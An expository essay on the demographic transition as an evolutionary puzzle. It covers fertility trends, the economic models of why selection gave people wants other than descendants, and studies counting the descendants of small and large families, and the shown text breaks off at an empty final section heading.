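# The demographic transition as a case of evolved preferences diverging from fitness

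## What happened to birth rates, and why is it an evolutionary puzzle?

The demographic transition is the lasting fall in a population's death rate, and then in its birth rate, as its economy develops. It began in Europe in the eighteenth century, and every country has now at least entered it. Before the transition, women commonly bore four to six children and lost about half of them. After it, most women have two children or fewer, and nearly all the children survive.

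The fall in births puzzles biologists because natural selection shaped human bodies and motives through differences in how many descendants people left. This suggests that people with more food, more money and healthier children should leave more descendants. Yet over two centuries people grew much richer and had fewer children. Economists and biologists cite this as the leading case of evolved desires that no longer promote reproductive success. Whether it deserves that status depends on exactly what happened and what evolutionary theory predicted.

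### The course of the transition

Demographers usually divide the transition into four stages, which Sear, Lawson and colleagues (2016) set out in *Understanding variation in human fertility*. In the first, high birth rates and high death rates keep the population small and stable. In the second, sanitation and health care improve and death rates fall, but birth rates stay high, so the population grows. In the third, birth rates fall too. In the fourth, both rates are low and growth stops. Sear and colleagues stress that this scheme describes what tends to happen but does not explain why.

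The usual measure of births is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she had children at the current rate for each age. Because it uses birth rates from a single year, it drops for a while when many women put off having children, even if they end up with as many as their mothers had. Small changes from year to year may therefore not reflect a change in how many children women have over their lives.

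Replacement fertility is the total fertility rate that keeps a population constant without migration. At that rate, women have an average of one daughter each who lives to childbearing age. It equals the number of births needed to get one girl, divided by the chance that a girl survives to that age. In The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde calculates Britain's rate as 2.06 births per girl (boys slightly outnumber girls at birth) divided by 0.98, or 2.1. Replacement took many more births when death rates were higher. If half of all girls die before they can have children, it takes 2.06 divided by 0.5, or about 4.1 births. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* (Aitken, 2024) puts the Neolithic average at four to six births, with at least half the children dying before sexual maturity, which is close to replacement. The fall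 from five births to two therefore overstates the fall in the number of surviving children, which is what matters for selection.

England and the rest of Britain come closest to the textbook pattern. Death rates there began to fall in the late eighteenth century while women kept having children at the old rate, and the population multiplied. Aitken puts it at 5 million in 1700, over 9 million in 1801 and over 30 million by the end of the nineteenth century. Fertility began to fall from nearly five children per woman only around 1870, roughly a century after death rates did. It fell below replacement about sixty years later, in the 1930s.

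France is an exception to the textbook account of falling birth rates. *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* (Blanc, 2023) finds that French fertility began to fall before the Revolution of 1789, more than a century ahead of any other country. France was no richer or healthier than its neighbours at the time. Works in Progress' *France's baby bust* describes a mostly poor, rural and illiterate country, one to two centuries behind England on those measures, where about 30 per cent of babies died in their first year and half of all children died before the age of five. In the one French village that Blanc and Wacziarg studied, births fell several decades before schooling rose, and there was no industry in or near the village, though a single village is weak evidence about the whole country. The French case is still hard to reconcile with the demographer John Cleland's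 claim, which Aitken quotes with approval, that fertility has not changed anywhere without a significant earlier change in mortality. French mortality may have fallen a little beforehand, but so many children still died that having a large family would have seemed prudent.

South Korea went through the same fall at several times the speed. Aitken calculates that the "tiger economies" of East Asia, including South Korea, took about 20 years on average to go from more than five births per woman to two or fewer. China took 23 years, and Albania, which banned all contraception until 1992, took 42. In *Demographic Transitions*, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026) dated the start and end of the declines in births and in deaths in each country and found that later transitions were substantially faster than earlier ones.

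The speed also rules out genetic change as the explanation, since twenty years is less than a human generation and too short for natural selection to substantially change a nation's genes. As Aitken argues, the people who had two children carried much the same genes as the parents who had five. The difference lay in their circumstances or in what they had learned to want.

### Where fertility stands now

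In the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), world fertility stands at 2.2 births per woman for 2024, against 3.3 in 1990 and around 5 in the 1960s. Of the 237 countries and areas it covers, 131 had rates below 2.1, and 68 per cent of the world's people live in them. They include India, China, Brazil, Russia and the United States, and they span every income group. Africa, at 4.0 births per woman, is the only region clearly above replacement, according to the Pew Research Center. The highest national rates, 5.9 in Chad and Somalia, appear in Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the "replacement level"?*

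The lowest rates are in East Asia. The 2025 rates were 0.695 in Taiwan, 0.80 in South Korea, 0.87 in Singapore and 1.14 in Japan (Hong Kong China News Agency, 2026). Singapore's rate was 1.24 a decade earlier (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*), and its government has budgeted nearly S$7 billion for marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year.

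Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity as a whole has probably dropped below replacement fertility. In *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) they write that this has never happened before, "not in wars or pandemics". The UN expects world fertility to reach 2.1 only in 2050. Part of the disagreement is about the replacement rate itself. Because more girls die young in poor countries and some countries have an excess of boys, Fernández-Villaverde puts the world's replacement rate at 2.21 (2.08 divided by 0.94). He estimates actual fertility at 2.18, after adjusting for countries that recorded fewer births than the UN had assumed. That gap of 0.03 is smaller than the differences among the standard sources. *Human Extinction* (2025) lists current estimates of 2.2, 2.25 and 2.29, and cites a finding that civil registers capture only 77 per cent of births across 194 countries.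 World fertility is clearly falling, but nobody can identify the exact year it crosses below replacement.

South Korea's fertility rate has recently risen. It rose by 0.05 in 2025, to 0.80, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). It then reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, and nine-month growth in births was the fastest since records began in 1981, according to the same newspaper's *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) puts the September rate at 0.95, but deaths still exceeded births by 4,705 and marriages fell 11.7 per cent from a year earlier. Even a rate of 0.95, if it lasted, would make each generation less than half the size of the one before. Most earlier rebounds in low-fertility countries have faded. *Anticipating Continued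 Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) reports that 55 countries and territories had fallen below 1.5 births per woman by 2006. Forty of them later recovered by at least 0.2, but 32 of those forty have since fallen back below 1.5.

### What counts as reproductive success

These figures alone don't show an evolutionary failure, because selection favors higher fitness, not simply more births. Fitness is an individual's expected contribution of descendants, or of copies of its genes, to later generations. After one generation, a woman who bears six children and loses four has done no better by this measure than a woman who bears two and raises both.

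Biologists often use a wider measure, inclusive fitness, which also counts a person's effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. A child carries half of a parent's genes by descent, and a niece or nephew carries on average a quarter of an aunt's. A childless woman whose help lets her sister raise two more children therefore passes on as much as if she had raised one child of her own. So a childless person does not necessarily have zero inclusive fitness, although a modern aunt would need to increase the size of her sister's family a great deal to make up for having no children of her own.

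Age and condition also matter because they affect reproductive value, the number of future offspring an individual can expect. Where half of all girls die young and the survivors bear four children each, a newborn girl has a reproductive value of two, a healthy woman about to start a family has four, and a woman of fifty has none. By this measure, parents in such a society lose twice as much when a daughter dies just before starting a family as when she dies at birth.

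Having fewer children may also be the better strategy, because parents face a quantity–quality trade-off between having more children and investing more in each. Sear and colleagues describe one of the earliest evolutionary studies of human fertility, in which the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones examined the long gaps between births among the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa. !Kung women carried their small children while they walked long distances to gather food. Blurton Jones assumed that birth intervals serve to maximise the number of children who survive, and tested whether the gaps struck the best balance between the effort of foraging and the effort of childbearing. On that reasoning, a mother who waits longer between births can end up with more living children, so low fertility is compatible with high fitness, at least up to a point.

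Economists describe people's aims in terms of utility, the quantity that people act as if they are maximising. If a couple can afford either a third child or a larger flat and they choose the flat, they get more utility from the flat. The definition does not require utility to track a person's number of descendants, and it would be surprising if the two always coincided.

Evolved preferences and fitness might still have roughly coincided for a long time. A proxy is something people pursue for its own sake because it used to go with fitness. Hungry people, for example, want food whether or not they care about having grandchildren. Pursuing a proxy works as long as it remains linked to fitness. A trait's ancestral environment is the range of past conditions in which selection shaped it, and a mismatch is a trait that raised fitness there but lowers it in the present environment. For example,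 newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest horizon, which on a dark beach is over the water, but near a lit road many crawl inland and die.

Turtle biologists can count dead hatchlings, but fitness is harder to measure in people, and writers on human evolution have sometimes not measured it. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, object that a difference between the ancestral environment and ours does not by itself make a mismatch. Fitness has to be measured, because if an old psychology responds to odd signals in a new environment and fitness does not suffer, then by definition nothing maladaptive has happened.

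### Vining's problem

In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), the demographer Daniel Vining called the low fertility of the well-off "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology". Sociobiology studies social behaviour as a product of natural selection. Vining described its basic postulate as the claim that individuals use favourable environments to increase their genetic representation in the next generation. If so, people with more "endowment", by which he meant wealth, success and measured aptitudes, should have more children. He found that they had fewer in contemporary urban societies.

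The prediction had support elsewhere. Sear and colleagues refer to a substantial body of work on high-fertility societies in which wealthier men and women had more children, as life history theory predicts. Sociobiologists could also point to some modern groups in which successful people had larger families. Vining argued that this positive link held only for people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, an unusual period of rising fertility, and that earlier and later cohorts showed the inverse pattern. He added that sociobiologists most often cited the exceptional cohorts.

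His article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints commentaries on its main articles along with the author's response. As the exchange continued, Vining published a reply titled *Relative fitness is enough* (1987). The reference list for that round includes David Lack's *The Natural Regulation of Animal Numbers* (1954), a classic source for the idea that birds lay about as many eggs as they can raise, which implies that a smaller brood can bring higher fitness.

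Selection acts on differences in relative fitness, which Stulp and colleagues define as an individual's fitness scaled to that of everyone else, whatever the population's average. Take 100 women, of whom 10 have three children each and 90 have one. Assume that half the children are girls, that all survive, and that daughters copy their mothers' family size exactly. The next generation has 60 women, 15 of them from the larger families, and the one after that has 45, half of them from the larger families. If all family sizes were scaled up by the same proportion, the population could grow while the shares shifted in the same way. So if the better-off consistently have fewer surviving children than their neighbours, their relative fitness is lower, and Vining's problem remains even though humans in the 1980s were more numerous than ever.

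It is a problem, though, rather than a demonstration. Stulp and colleagues give several reasons why a count of children is an imperfect measure of fitness. High fertility now may disadvantage a family later. In a growing or shrinking population, the timing of births matters as well as their number, and they cite an analysis in which a well-timed birth could raise fitness more than additional births. Counting children also doesn't show whether any gene has become more or less common, which requires the trait in question to be heritable and genetically associated with fitness. In the final part of his article, Vining considered whether differences in fertility were altering the distribution of human traits, including IQ, and judged that environmental changes caused the great bulk of the observed shifts.

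In the same years, there was a broader dispute about what researchers could learn from modern family sizes. Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mental mechanisms that selection left behind, argued that no organism has, or could have, a general-purpose mechanism for maximising fitness. They thought people have many specific responses suited to hunter-gatherer life, so researchers could learn little about how those responses evolved from the number of children people have in a modern city. They dismissed research on those numbers as "counting babies". Human behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour varies with local conditions, replied that people are flexible enough to adjust to many changes in their surroundings, and that finding out where they succeed and where they fail is a good way to discover which signals they respond to.

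The psychologists' argument defends evolutionary theory against Vining by giving up the postulate he attacked. If people never aimed at fitness, low fertility among the successful doesn't refute the theory. But it remains unexplained until somebody specifies which evolved responses produce it and why they do so now. Stulp and colleagues accept the psychologists' main premise, that there is no all-purpose maximiser, but still insist on counting babies. This seems the right combination, because the premise allows for mismatch and only the counts can show whether there is one.

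### Three questions that look like one

People who cite the demographic transition as an evolutionary puzzle often conflate three observations: fertility fell over time as incomes rose, rich countries have fewer births than poor ones, and richer people have fewer children than their poorer neighbours. These need not have the same cause, and the first two can be true even when the third is false. Suppose the poor average five children and the rich six in a poor country, while the poor average 1.5 and the rich 1.8 in a rich country. Richer people have more children in both countries, but the rich country has far fewer births. If the poor country comes to resemble the rich one, its fertility will fall as its income rises.

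Birth rates fell in both eighteenth-century France and twentieth-century South Korea, which had little in common economically, so rising income alone looks like a poor explanation. Falling mortality seems a better one. Aitken finds that world fertility and infant mortality since 1960 lie almost on a straight line (R² = 0.94), and that in sub-Saharan Africa births declined along with infant deaths but apparently not with any rise in prosperity. However, two series that both decline steadily for sixty years will correlate closely whether or not one affects the other, so the fit is weaker evidence than the high R² might seem to be.

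Comparisons between countries mix that history with every other difference between the countries. The pattern across countries has also become less regular. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner find that fertility declines increasingly began at very different income levels, especially in the late twentieth century. China now has about one birth per woman, while the much richer United States, Britain and France have 1.5 or 1.6. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick report that the recent fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. They suggest that very rich countries may end up with the highest fertility in the world, though still below replacement.

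Vining's problem concerns differences in relative fitness between neighbours. If every couple in a country went from five children to two at the same time, no family would outreproduce another, and selection would have no difference to act on. The historical fall would still be puzzling, but the question would be whether a couple who stop at one child today could leave more descendants by having four with the same money and the same house. If so, they are leaving fewer descendants than their resources allow, regardless of how many children their neighbours have.

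Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect that, within countries, people with higher incomes and more education will come to have more children than those with less. If they are right, the inverse pattern that troubled Vining will disappear, and the rich will again have more children than the poor, perhaps 1.6 compared with 1.3. New data would then fit sociobiology's postulate fairly well within countries, even though the population was shrinking by a quarter or more each generation.

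## Why would selection make people want anything other than descendants?

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, yet people want food, sex, rest and company for their own sake, and many would rather have more of these than another child. Someone who wanted only descendants would eat just to stay alive and fertile, and would take no pleasure in the meal itself. Since the 1990s a few economists have tried to explain why selection would favour wanting these other things. They argue that wanting only descendants works well for someone who already knows what leads to descendants, but nobody is born with that knowledge.

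### What ancestors learned and what individuals can see

These economists borrow a model from the study of firms. In a principal–agent problem, a principal, such as the owner of a company, relies on an agent, such as a manager, who knows things the owner does not. The owner designs a contract that gives the manager a reason to act in the owner's interest. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, credits the game theorist Kenneth Binmore with the idea of treating nature as the principal and the individual as the agent. "Nature" here means the results of selection over many generations. The comparison is loose in one respect, because an owner must take a manager's tastes as given, whereas selection shapes the tastes themselves.

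A forager knows where the berries are ripe this week, which is too recent for selection to have built in. She can't tell from her own life how much fat or fruit she needs to raise healthy children, but selection has had thousands of generations to shape her appetite for them. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, model a forager who chooses which foods to look for and where to look. She can observe the changing chance of finding each food in each place, but not the effect of a mixed diet on fertility, which stays much the same. She therefore does best with an inborn liking for the right mixture and the freedom to decide where to find it. If the chances of finding food had also stayed the same for long enough, selection could have fixed where she looks as well.

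A fixed routine also becomes unwieldy as the number of choices grows. With 100 foods there are 4,950 possible pairs, and a creature without preferences would need a separate instruction for each pair. A creature that likes each food to some degree needs only 100 settings and a rule to choose the food it likes more. Robson compares this with the chess program Deep Blue. Such a program can search only a few moves ahead, so it scores the positions it reaches by which pieces remain and where they stand. Programmers can estimate those scores from many complete games, so that a rook's score reflects how much rooks contribute to winning. A liking for food, like a rook's score, gives a value of its own to something that is valuable only as a means. Designers of machine-learning systems also have to decide whether to do this when they pick a reward.

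### Why people can't learn enough from their own children

Someone who wanted only descendants would have little chance to learn by experience which way of life produces the most children, because a person has only a few. Animals can learn well when the results come quickly, and a bird can try for food hundreds of times. Robson cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of a reward. The birds gave up some reward early on to learn the odds and came within 5 per cent of the best possible result.

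Robson and Robalino show the disadvantage of this with a small example. Option A gives one child with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, for an average of 5/3. Option B gives one child with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3, for an average of 4/3. One type of person is born preferring A. Another type has no preference, tries each option once, and then commits to whichever gave more children, tossing a coin if they tie.

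The experimenter sees two children from A and one from B with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and then chooses A. The two trials tie with probability 4/9, and the coin then picks A half the time, which adds 2/9. So the experimenter ends up with A only 2/3 of the time and averages 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3, or 14/9 children, about 1.56 compared with 1.67 for the person born preferring A. If children inherit their parent's type, even this small gap halves the number of experimenters relative to the other type about every ten generations. A second trial of each option would raise the chance of picking A only to 74 per cent.

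In the same example, if conditions change so that B becomes the better option, the people born preferring A average 4/3 children while the experimenters still average 14/9. If A is better in some places and B in others, people born preferring A average more children than the experimenters only if A is better in more than two thirds of those places. An inborn preference can therefore work well for a very long time while conditions resemble those of the past, but it can fail when they change.

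The inborn taste needn't be for one fixed option. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers people who face gambles with unknown odds. If their utility reflects how fast each outcome produces offspring, a simple rule of thumb lets them adapt quickly to any odds. Robson also proves the converse, that any rule that does this well for all possible odds must amount to following that same utility function. The theory therefore predicts wants, which leave room for learning, and not just fixed habits.

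### Wants that correct mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, prove that people who correctly interpreted all their evidence would do best if they wanted only descendants. People who misread their evidence in some situations do better if they also get utility from acts such as eating and having sex. Mutation and selection can fairly easily change how strongly people want sex. It would be far harder to build in the knowledge that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time, and that the chance varies with the partner's age and health.

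In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a person decides whether to take an opportunity, such as a chance to eat, and succeeds if she survives long enough to reproduce. Suppose her chance of success if she goes hungry is always one third, but her impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1. Her chance if she eats varies evenly between 0 and 1, and she knows it exactly. If she cares only about success, she eats whenever eating seems safer, and she succeeds half the time. She often refuses food when she should accept it, because she tends to think that going hungry is safer than it is. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that she succeeds most often if eating is itself worth one third as much to her as success. She then eats more often, and her success rate rises to 52.5 per cent. Perfect judgement would give her 55.6 per cent.

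The taste makes up for her error, so its strength depends on that error rather than on how good food is for her. Only her error in close decisions matters, because a slight liking won't change her mind when the choice is clear. People need no separate taste for an act whose value they already understand. If they like sex and know that courtship leads to it, they don't need to enjoy courtship. By the same reasoning, a strong wish for many children would have added little to fitness when people already wanted sex and could do little to prevent the births that followed.

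Samuelson and Swinkels also warn against treating every conflict between desire and judgement as a mismatch. A diner may believe that she shouldn't eat a steak, eat it anyway, and wish she had never entered the restaurant. Their model produces such conflicts even in the environment where the taste evolved, because the desire there was often right when the judgement was wrong. So even when people want things they think are bad for their families, those wants may still promote fitness.

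### Offspring plus a built-in term

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, assume a better reasoner, who draws the right conclusions from everything she observes and lacks only the information she could have gained from her ancestors' experience. They write *s* for that ancestral information, *t* for what she observes, *x* for her action and *y* for her offspring, adjusted for quality.

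She could reach the best action in three ways. She could be born knowing *s* and want only offspring. She could have a separate desire for the right action in every situation, which would make her an automaton. Or she could have wants that reflect *s* and use her own observations to satisfy them. Rayo and Robson reject the first two as unrealistic. People aren't born knowing that a mate's immune system affects their children's health, for instance, but mates with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to them. And the automaton would need an immense list of desires.

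Their main theorem concerns the third way. Given some conditions, including diminishing returns to each action, the agent will always choose the best action if her utility is

U = y + α(x, s).

In the theorem's model, a person values offspring and also values certain actions for their own sake, by an amount α that depends on ancestral information. Valuing offspring alone would work only by coincidence. But the theorem doesn't show that people have a separate wish for children. Her offspring depend on her actions and circumstances, so the same wants can be written as a function of those, with no term for offspring.

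A simple case shows what the built-in term does. Suppose that there is a best number of hours a day to spend getting food, and that fitness falls with the square of the distance from it. Ancestral experience points to *s* hours and her own observations point to *t*. The best choice is a weighted average, λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ is larger the more reliable the ancestral information is compared with her own. She will choose exactly this if her utility is

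U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)².

The second term makes it unpleasant to depart from what worked for her ancestors. If ancestral experience is worthless, λ is zero and she wants only offspring. As λ approaches one, she does what worked for them whatever she sees. Rayo and Robson illustrate the difference with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers have to cross so many, but hikers worry more about polar bears. A fixed fear of large animals with fangs serves hikers well because there is rarely a good reason to approach one, whereas crossing a river is often worthwhile and is better left to the hiker's judgment.

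### When conditions change

In the food example, suppose ancestral experience points to eight hours a day, λ is 3/4, and the agent's own estimates are typically off by about two hours. In the ancestral environment, the built-in term reduces her average loss of fitness from 4 units to 1. Now suppose food becomes so easy to get that two hours would be best. She can see this from her own observations, but she still spends 6.5 hours on average because the built-in term makes a two-hour day feel wrong. Her average loss is now 20.5 units, while someone who wanted only offspring would still lose 4. In this example, the built-in term does more harm than good once the best number of hours is more than about 2.6 away from the ancestral eight.

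The more reliable the ancestral information was, the further it now pulls her from the best choice. Evidence could change her mind if she merely believed that eight hours was best, but it can't correct a preference in the same way. People still like sweet things after learning that sugar is bad for them.

Rayo and Robson apply this reasoning to modern life. They write that people now "readily sacrifice expected offspring" to consume more of other things, and they cite the demographic transition as dramatic evidence. They add that the mechanism may no longer be best for fitness now that conditions have changed greatly, with contraception among the main changes.

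The transition supports the premise that people value things other than offspring. But a taste for other goods explains only why people have fewer children than they could, not why they had fewer as they grew richer. Suppose a couple's utility is the number of their children plus twice the natural logarithm of what they spend on everything else. If each child costs 10 and their income is 50, they do best to spend 20 on other things and have three children. If their income doubles and nothing else changes, they still spend 20 on other things and have eight children. If the cost of a child also rises to 25, they spend 50 on other things and have two. The couple's strong taste for other goods is the same throughout, and their family shrinks only because children become more expensive. Some other formulas could make richer couples want fewer children at the same cost, but the theory would then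 have to explain why selection produced that formula.

Robson (2007), in *A 'Bioeconomic' View of the Neolithic and Recent Demographic Transitions*, asks why people did not use their extra income to have more offspring. His models reproduce the fall in fertility by giving people evolved preferences over both the number and the quality of their children. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a later version of the joint work, Rayo and Robson (2013) also apply the theory of built-in wants to the transition. They predict that the strength of a want depends on how ignorant people are of its importance for fitness, not simply on how important it is.

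That prediction matters because the transition can't independently confirm a theory that it motivated. Some of the other evidence is suggestive. Monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes, but they quickly learn it by watching a frightened monkey. Teaching them to fear flowers is much harder. This fits Rayo and Robson's model, which implies that individuals copy others more closely where ancestral information is more reliable. But the experiments predate the model, and fear of snakes is weak evidence about why couples stop at two children.

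More recent work in this field has concentrated on other questions. *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson, 2026) covers impatience, risk and how utility adapts to circumstances, and includes a chapter called "Discounting quality and quantity". Neither the publisher's description nor the chapter titles mention the fall in fertility. Robson and Robalino want future research to combine genetic and cultural inheritance. A purely genetic theory doesn't explain why births began to fall a century earlier in France than in England, since people in both countries had much the same evolved wants.

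### Could these wants still maximise reproduction?

Bergstrom (2003), in *An Evolutionary View of Family Conflict and Cooperation*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar premises. He says economists usually think the brain's pleasure centres have hijacked human preferences, so that people treat children as one consumer good among many. He calls the demographic transition "Exhibit A" for this view, and finds the evidence that modern Western families don't maximise their number of children, or even grandchildren, "seems simply overwhelming".

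But he argues that wanting other things is not in itself a sign that anything has gone wrong. A woman does better to space her births, as in Blurton Jones's account of the !Kung. The best spacing depends on her health, her food supply and the help she can expect, and working it out would be extremely hard. She may do better by simply wanting good food and rest, which the anthropologist Alan Rogers suggested would give her the strength to bear and care for children.

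Bergstrom therefore proposes that although people want many things besides children, selection has balanced these wants so that they roughly maximise reproduction in the long run. He does not expect the hypothesis to prove entirely correct, but thinks it might be close enough to the truth to explain otherwise puzzling preferences.

Bergstrom applies it mainly to conflict within families, where it does fairly well. For example, it predicts that a man will care less for his wife's children by an earlier husband than for his own, and he cites evidence that stepfathers abuse children far more often than biological fathers do. This evidence bears on whose children people favour, but much less on how many they choose to have. People's feelings could be well adapted for favouring their own children but badly adapted for choosing how many to have.

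Bergstrom's hypothesis is close to Rayo and Robson's theorem if it is about the ancestral environment, and low fertility today does not contradict it. If it is about people now, it conflicts with evidence he calls overwhelming, unless counting children and grandchildren mismeasures fitness. Bergstrom allows for this, since the quantity–quality trade-off may mean that children with fewer siblings have more children themselves. For his hypothesis to hold today, that advantage would have to be large enough to make up for the children their parents did not have.

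## Do small families leave more descendants in the long run?

A couple with two children will end up with more descendants than a couple with four if each child in the smaller family leaves more than twice as many descendants as each child in the larger one. If low fertility worked this way today, the fall in births would not be an evolutionary failure. Biologists have proposed several ways small families could leave more descendants in the long run. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested the idea by counting grandchildren and later descendants.

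### Why the largest brood isn't always the best

In the 1940s, the ornithologist David Lack developed the idea that birds lay about as many eggs as they can raise. At the time, biologists thought that birds in dangerous places laid more eggs because the species needed them to make up for its losses. Lack objected that selection acts on individuals, so the descendants of birds that raise more young soon outnumber the rest.

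Suppose a lone chick has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and each extra chick in the nest lowers every chick's chance by ten percentage points. A brood of three then produces 2.1 survivors on average, a brood of five produces 2.5, and a brood of eight produces only 1.6. Birds that lay five eggs will spread, although they could lay eight.

Biologists can test this by moving hatchlings between nests. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, describe mixed results. In some species the natural brood size produces the most survivors, but in others parents raise more young when experimenters add hatchlings, or even when they remove some. Kestrels with enlarged broods raise more young that season, but they are more likely to die before breeding again, and they leave fewer offspring over their lives. A fair test must therefore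 follow the parents beyond one season.

Lack argued that birds with smaller broods can raise more surviving young. His argument can't apply directly to people in rich countries, because nearly all children there survive whether they have one sibling or five. A small family could catch up in number of descendants only later, if its children had more children of their own or if its line were more likely to survive hard times. A test in people therefore has to follow the children too.

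### How a small family could come out ahead

Small families could leave more descendants in the long run if children inherit their parents' good condition, such as health or wealth. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, note that parents may then do better with fewer offspring in a better state.

In a hypothetical example, rich parents can have either two children who stay rich or three who grow up poor. In later generations, rich descendants have two children each and poor ones have 1.8. The larger family has more grandchildren, 5.4 compared with 4, and stays ahead for two more generations. The smaller family overtakes it in the fifth generation, with 32 descendants compared with 31.5, and then pulls further ahead. A researcher who counted only as far as grandchildren would therefore wrongly conclude that the larger family leaves more descendants in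 the long run. But the example works only because it assumes that each generation passes on the full advantage of being rich.

Competition could also favor small families. Hill and Reeve (2005), in *Low fertility in humans as the evolutionary outcome of snowballing resource games*, point out that earlier attempts to explain low fertility among the rich by natural selection had all predicted the opposite. A simple contest shows why. Suppose two families each have 3 units to divide between raising children and competing for a secure position. Only the winner's line survives, and each family's chance of winning equals its share of what the two spend on competing. When both spend 2 units on children and 1 on competing, neither can gain by changing its plan. If both become twice as rich, they spend 4 units on children and 2 on competing, so they have more children.

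The result changes if small leads become decisive. Suppose that outspending a rival two to one now gives a richer family a 64-to-1 advantage instead of a 2-to-1 advantage. Each family then spends 4.5 units on competing and only 1.5 on children, which is less than it spent on children when it was poor. In their own model, Hill and Reeve assume that the wealth a family builds up strongly affects whether its line survives. They predict lower fertility where resources are more plentiful and where investing to gain more can sharply improve the line's chances. They think this could explain why richer people have fewer children, both within and between populations.

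Boone and Kessler, in *More status or more children?* (1999), argue that high-status families get food and protection first in a famine or other crisis, so parents who spend on status may have fewer children but more descendants after the crisis. If two lines start at the same size, and the low-status line grows by 20 per cent each generation while the high-status line does not grow, the low-status line is about six times as large after ten generations. A famine that then kills 90 per cent of the low-status line but only 20 per cent of the high-status line leaves the first at 62 per cent of its original size and the second at 80 per cent. Sergey Orlov, who extended their model, found that when crises are severe enough, families do best to put status first whatever the state of the economy.

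All three arguments are logically sound and show that low fertility could in principle maximise fitness. The actual outcome depends on how long a family's advantages last and whether they lead to extra descendants.

### Counting descendants in modern populations

In the 1990s, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues ran an early test of Lack's reasoning on about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. If it applied to them, men with a moderate number of children should have had the most grandchildren. Children from smaller families got more education and earned more, but they did not have enough extra children to make up for their smaller number. Kaplan concluded that people evolved to invest in wealth and status because these used to lead to more descendants. Ulrich Mueller (2001) also found no advantage to average-sized families among American military personnel and German physicians.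 But these studies used unusual groups and stopped at the next generation.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed families for much longer. They started with 14,192 births at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They traced 98 per cent of these people and excluded the few who emigrated permanently before age 60, leaving a cohort of 13,672. They then used national registers to identify the cohort's children, grandchildren and later descendants up to the end of 2009. They also had records of the families in which the cohort grew up, so they could study the effects of both coming from a small family and having one.

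Members of the cohort from families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more, were much more likely to go to university, and had higher incomes. These benefits of a small family were greatest in well-off families, and most of them persisted among the cohort's children and grandchildren.

But those descendants were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry, and they did not have more children. If anything, coming from a large family was a slight advantage. People from families of seven or more had a long-run fitness about an eighth of a standard deviation higher than those from families of one or two, even after the researchers adjusted for social position and other differences at birth.

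To estimate fitness, Goodman and colleagues gave each living descendant a reproductive value *v*, based on the person's age, sex and family size and on Swedish birth and death rates in 2009. They multiplied it by *r*, the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member, and added up the results:

fitness = Σ *r* × *v*.

A granddaughter who is expected to have 1.8 children adds 0.25 × 1.8, or 0.45, while a daughter past childbearing age adds nothing herself. The sum over living descendants is the expected number of times they will pass on a given gene from that cohort member.

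Fitness rose with the number of children in almost a straight line across the whole range, for people from both richer and poorer backgrounds, and did not level off among the largest families. The number of children that would have maximised fitness was therefore far above the cohort's average of 1.7. This contradicts Lack's argument, which predicts that fitness would rise up to some moderate family size and then fall. Goodman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between a person's number of children and estimated fitness, so the number of children accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in fitness. The correlation with fitness was 0.97 for the number of grandchildren.

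The correlation of 0.84 between number of children and estimated fitness is weaker evidence than it looks. The averages imply that about a quarter of the cohort had no children, so their estimated fitness was zero however children in other families fared. Since all descendants come through children, the two numbers would correlate even if children from large families did somewhat worse. The straight-line relationship is better evidence, because the line would have bent downwards if children from large families did much worse.

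Genetic studies also suggest that small families do not leave more grandchildren. A genetic correlation measures how far the same genetic differences affect two traits. If genes that led people to have more children also left those children less able to reproduce, the genetic correlation between numbers of children and grandchildren would be low or negative. Zietsch, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2014), in *Perfect genetic correlation between number of offspring and grandoffspring*, found that it was 1 in an industrialised population. In Finland, Bolund (2017) found correlations between 0.79 and 0.92, which tended to be lower after the demographic transition and among people with fewer resources. Larger families may have become somewhat worse for the children's own reproduction, but the correlation would have to fall much further before people with genes for small families had more grandchildren.

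### Fewer births, but as many breeding children

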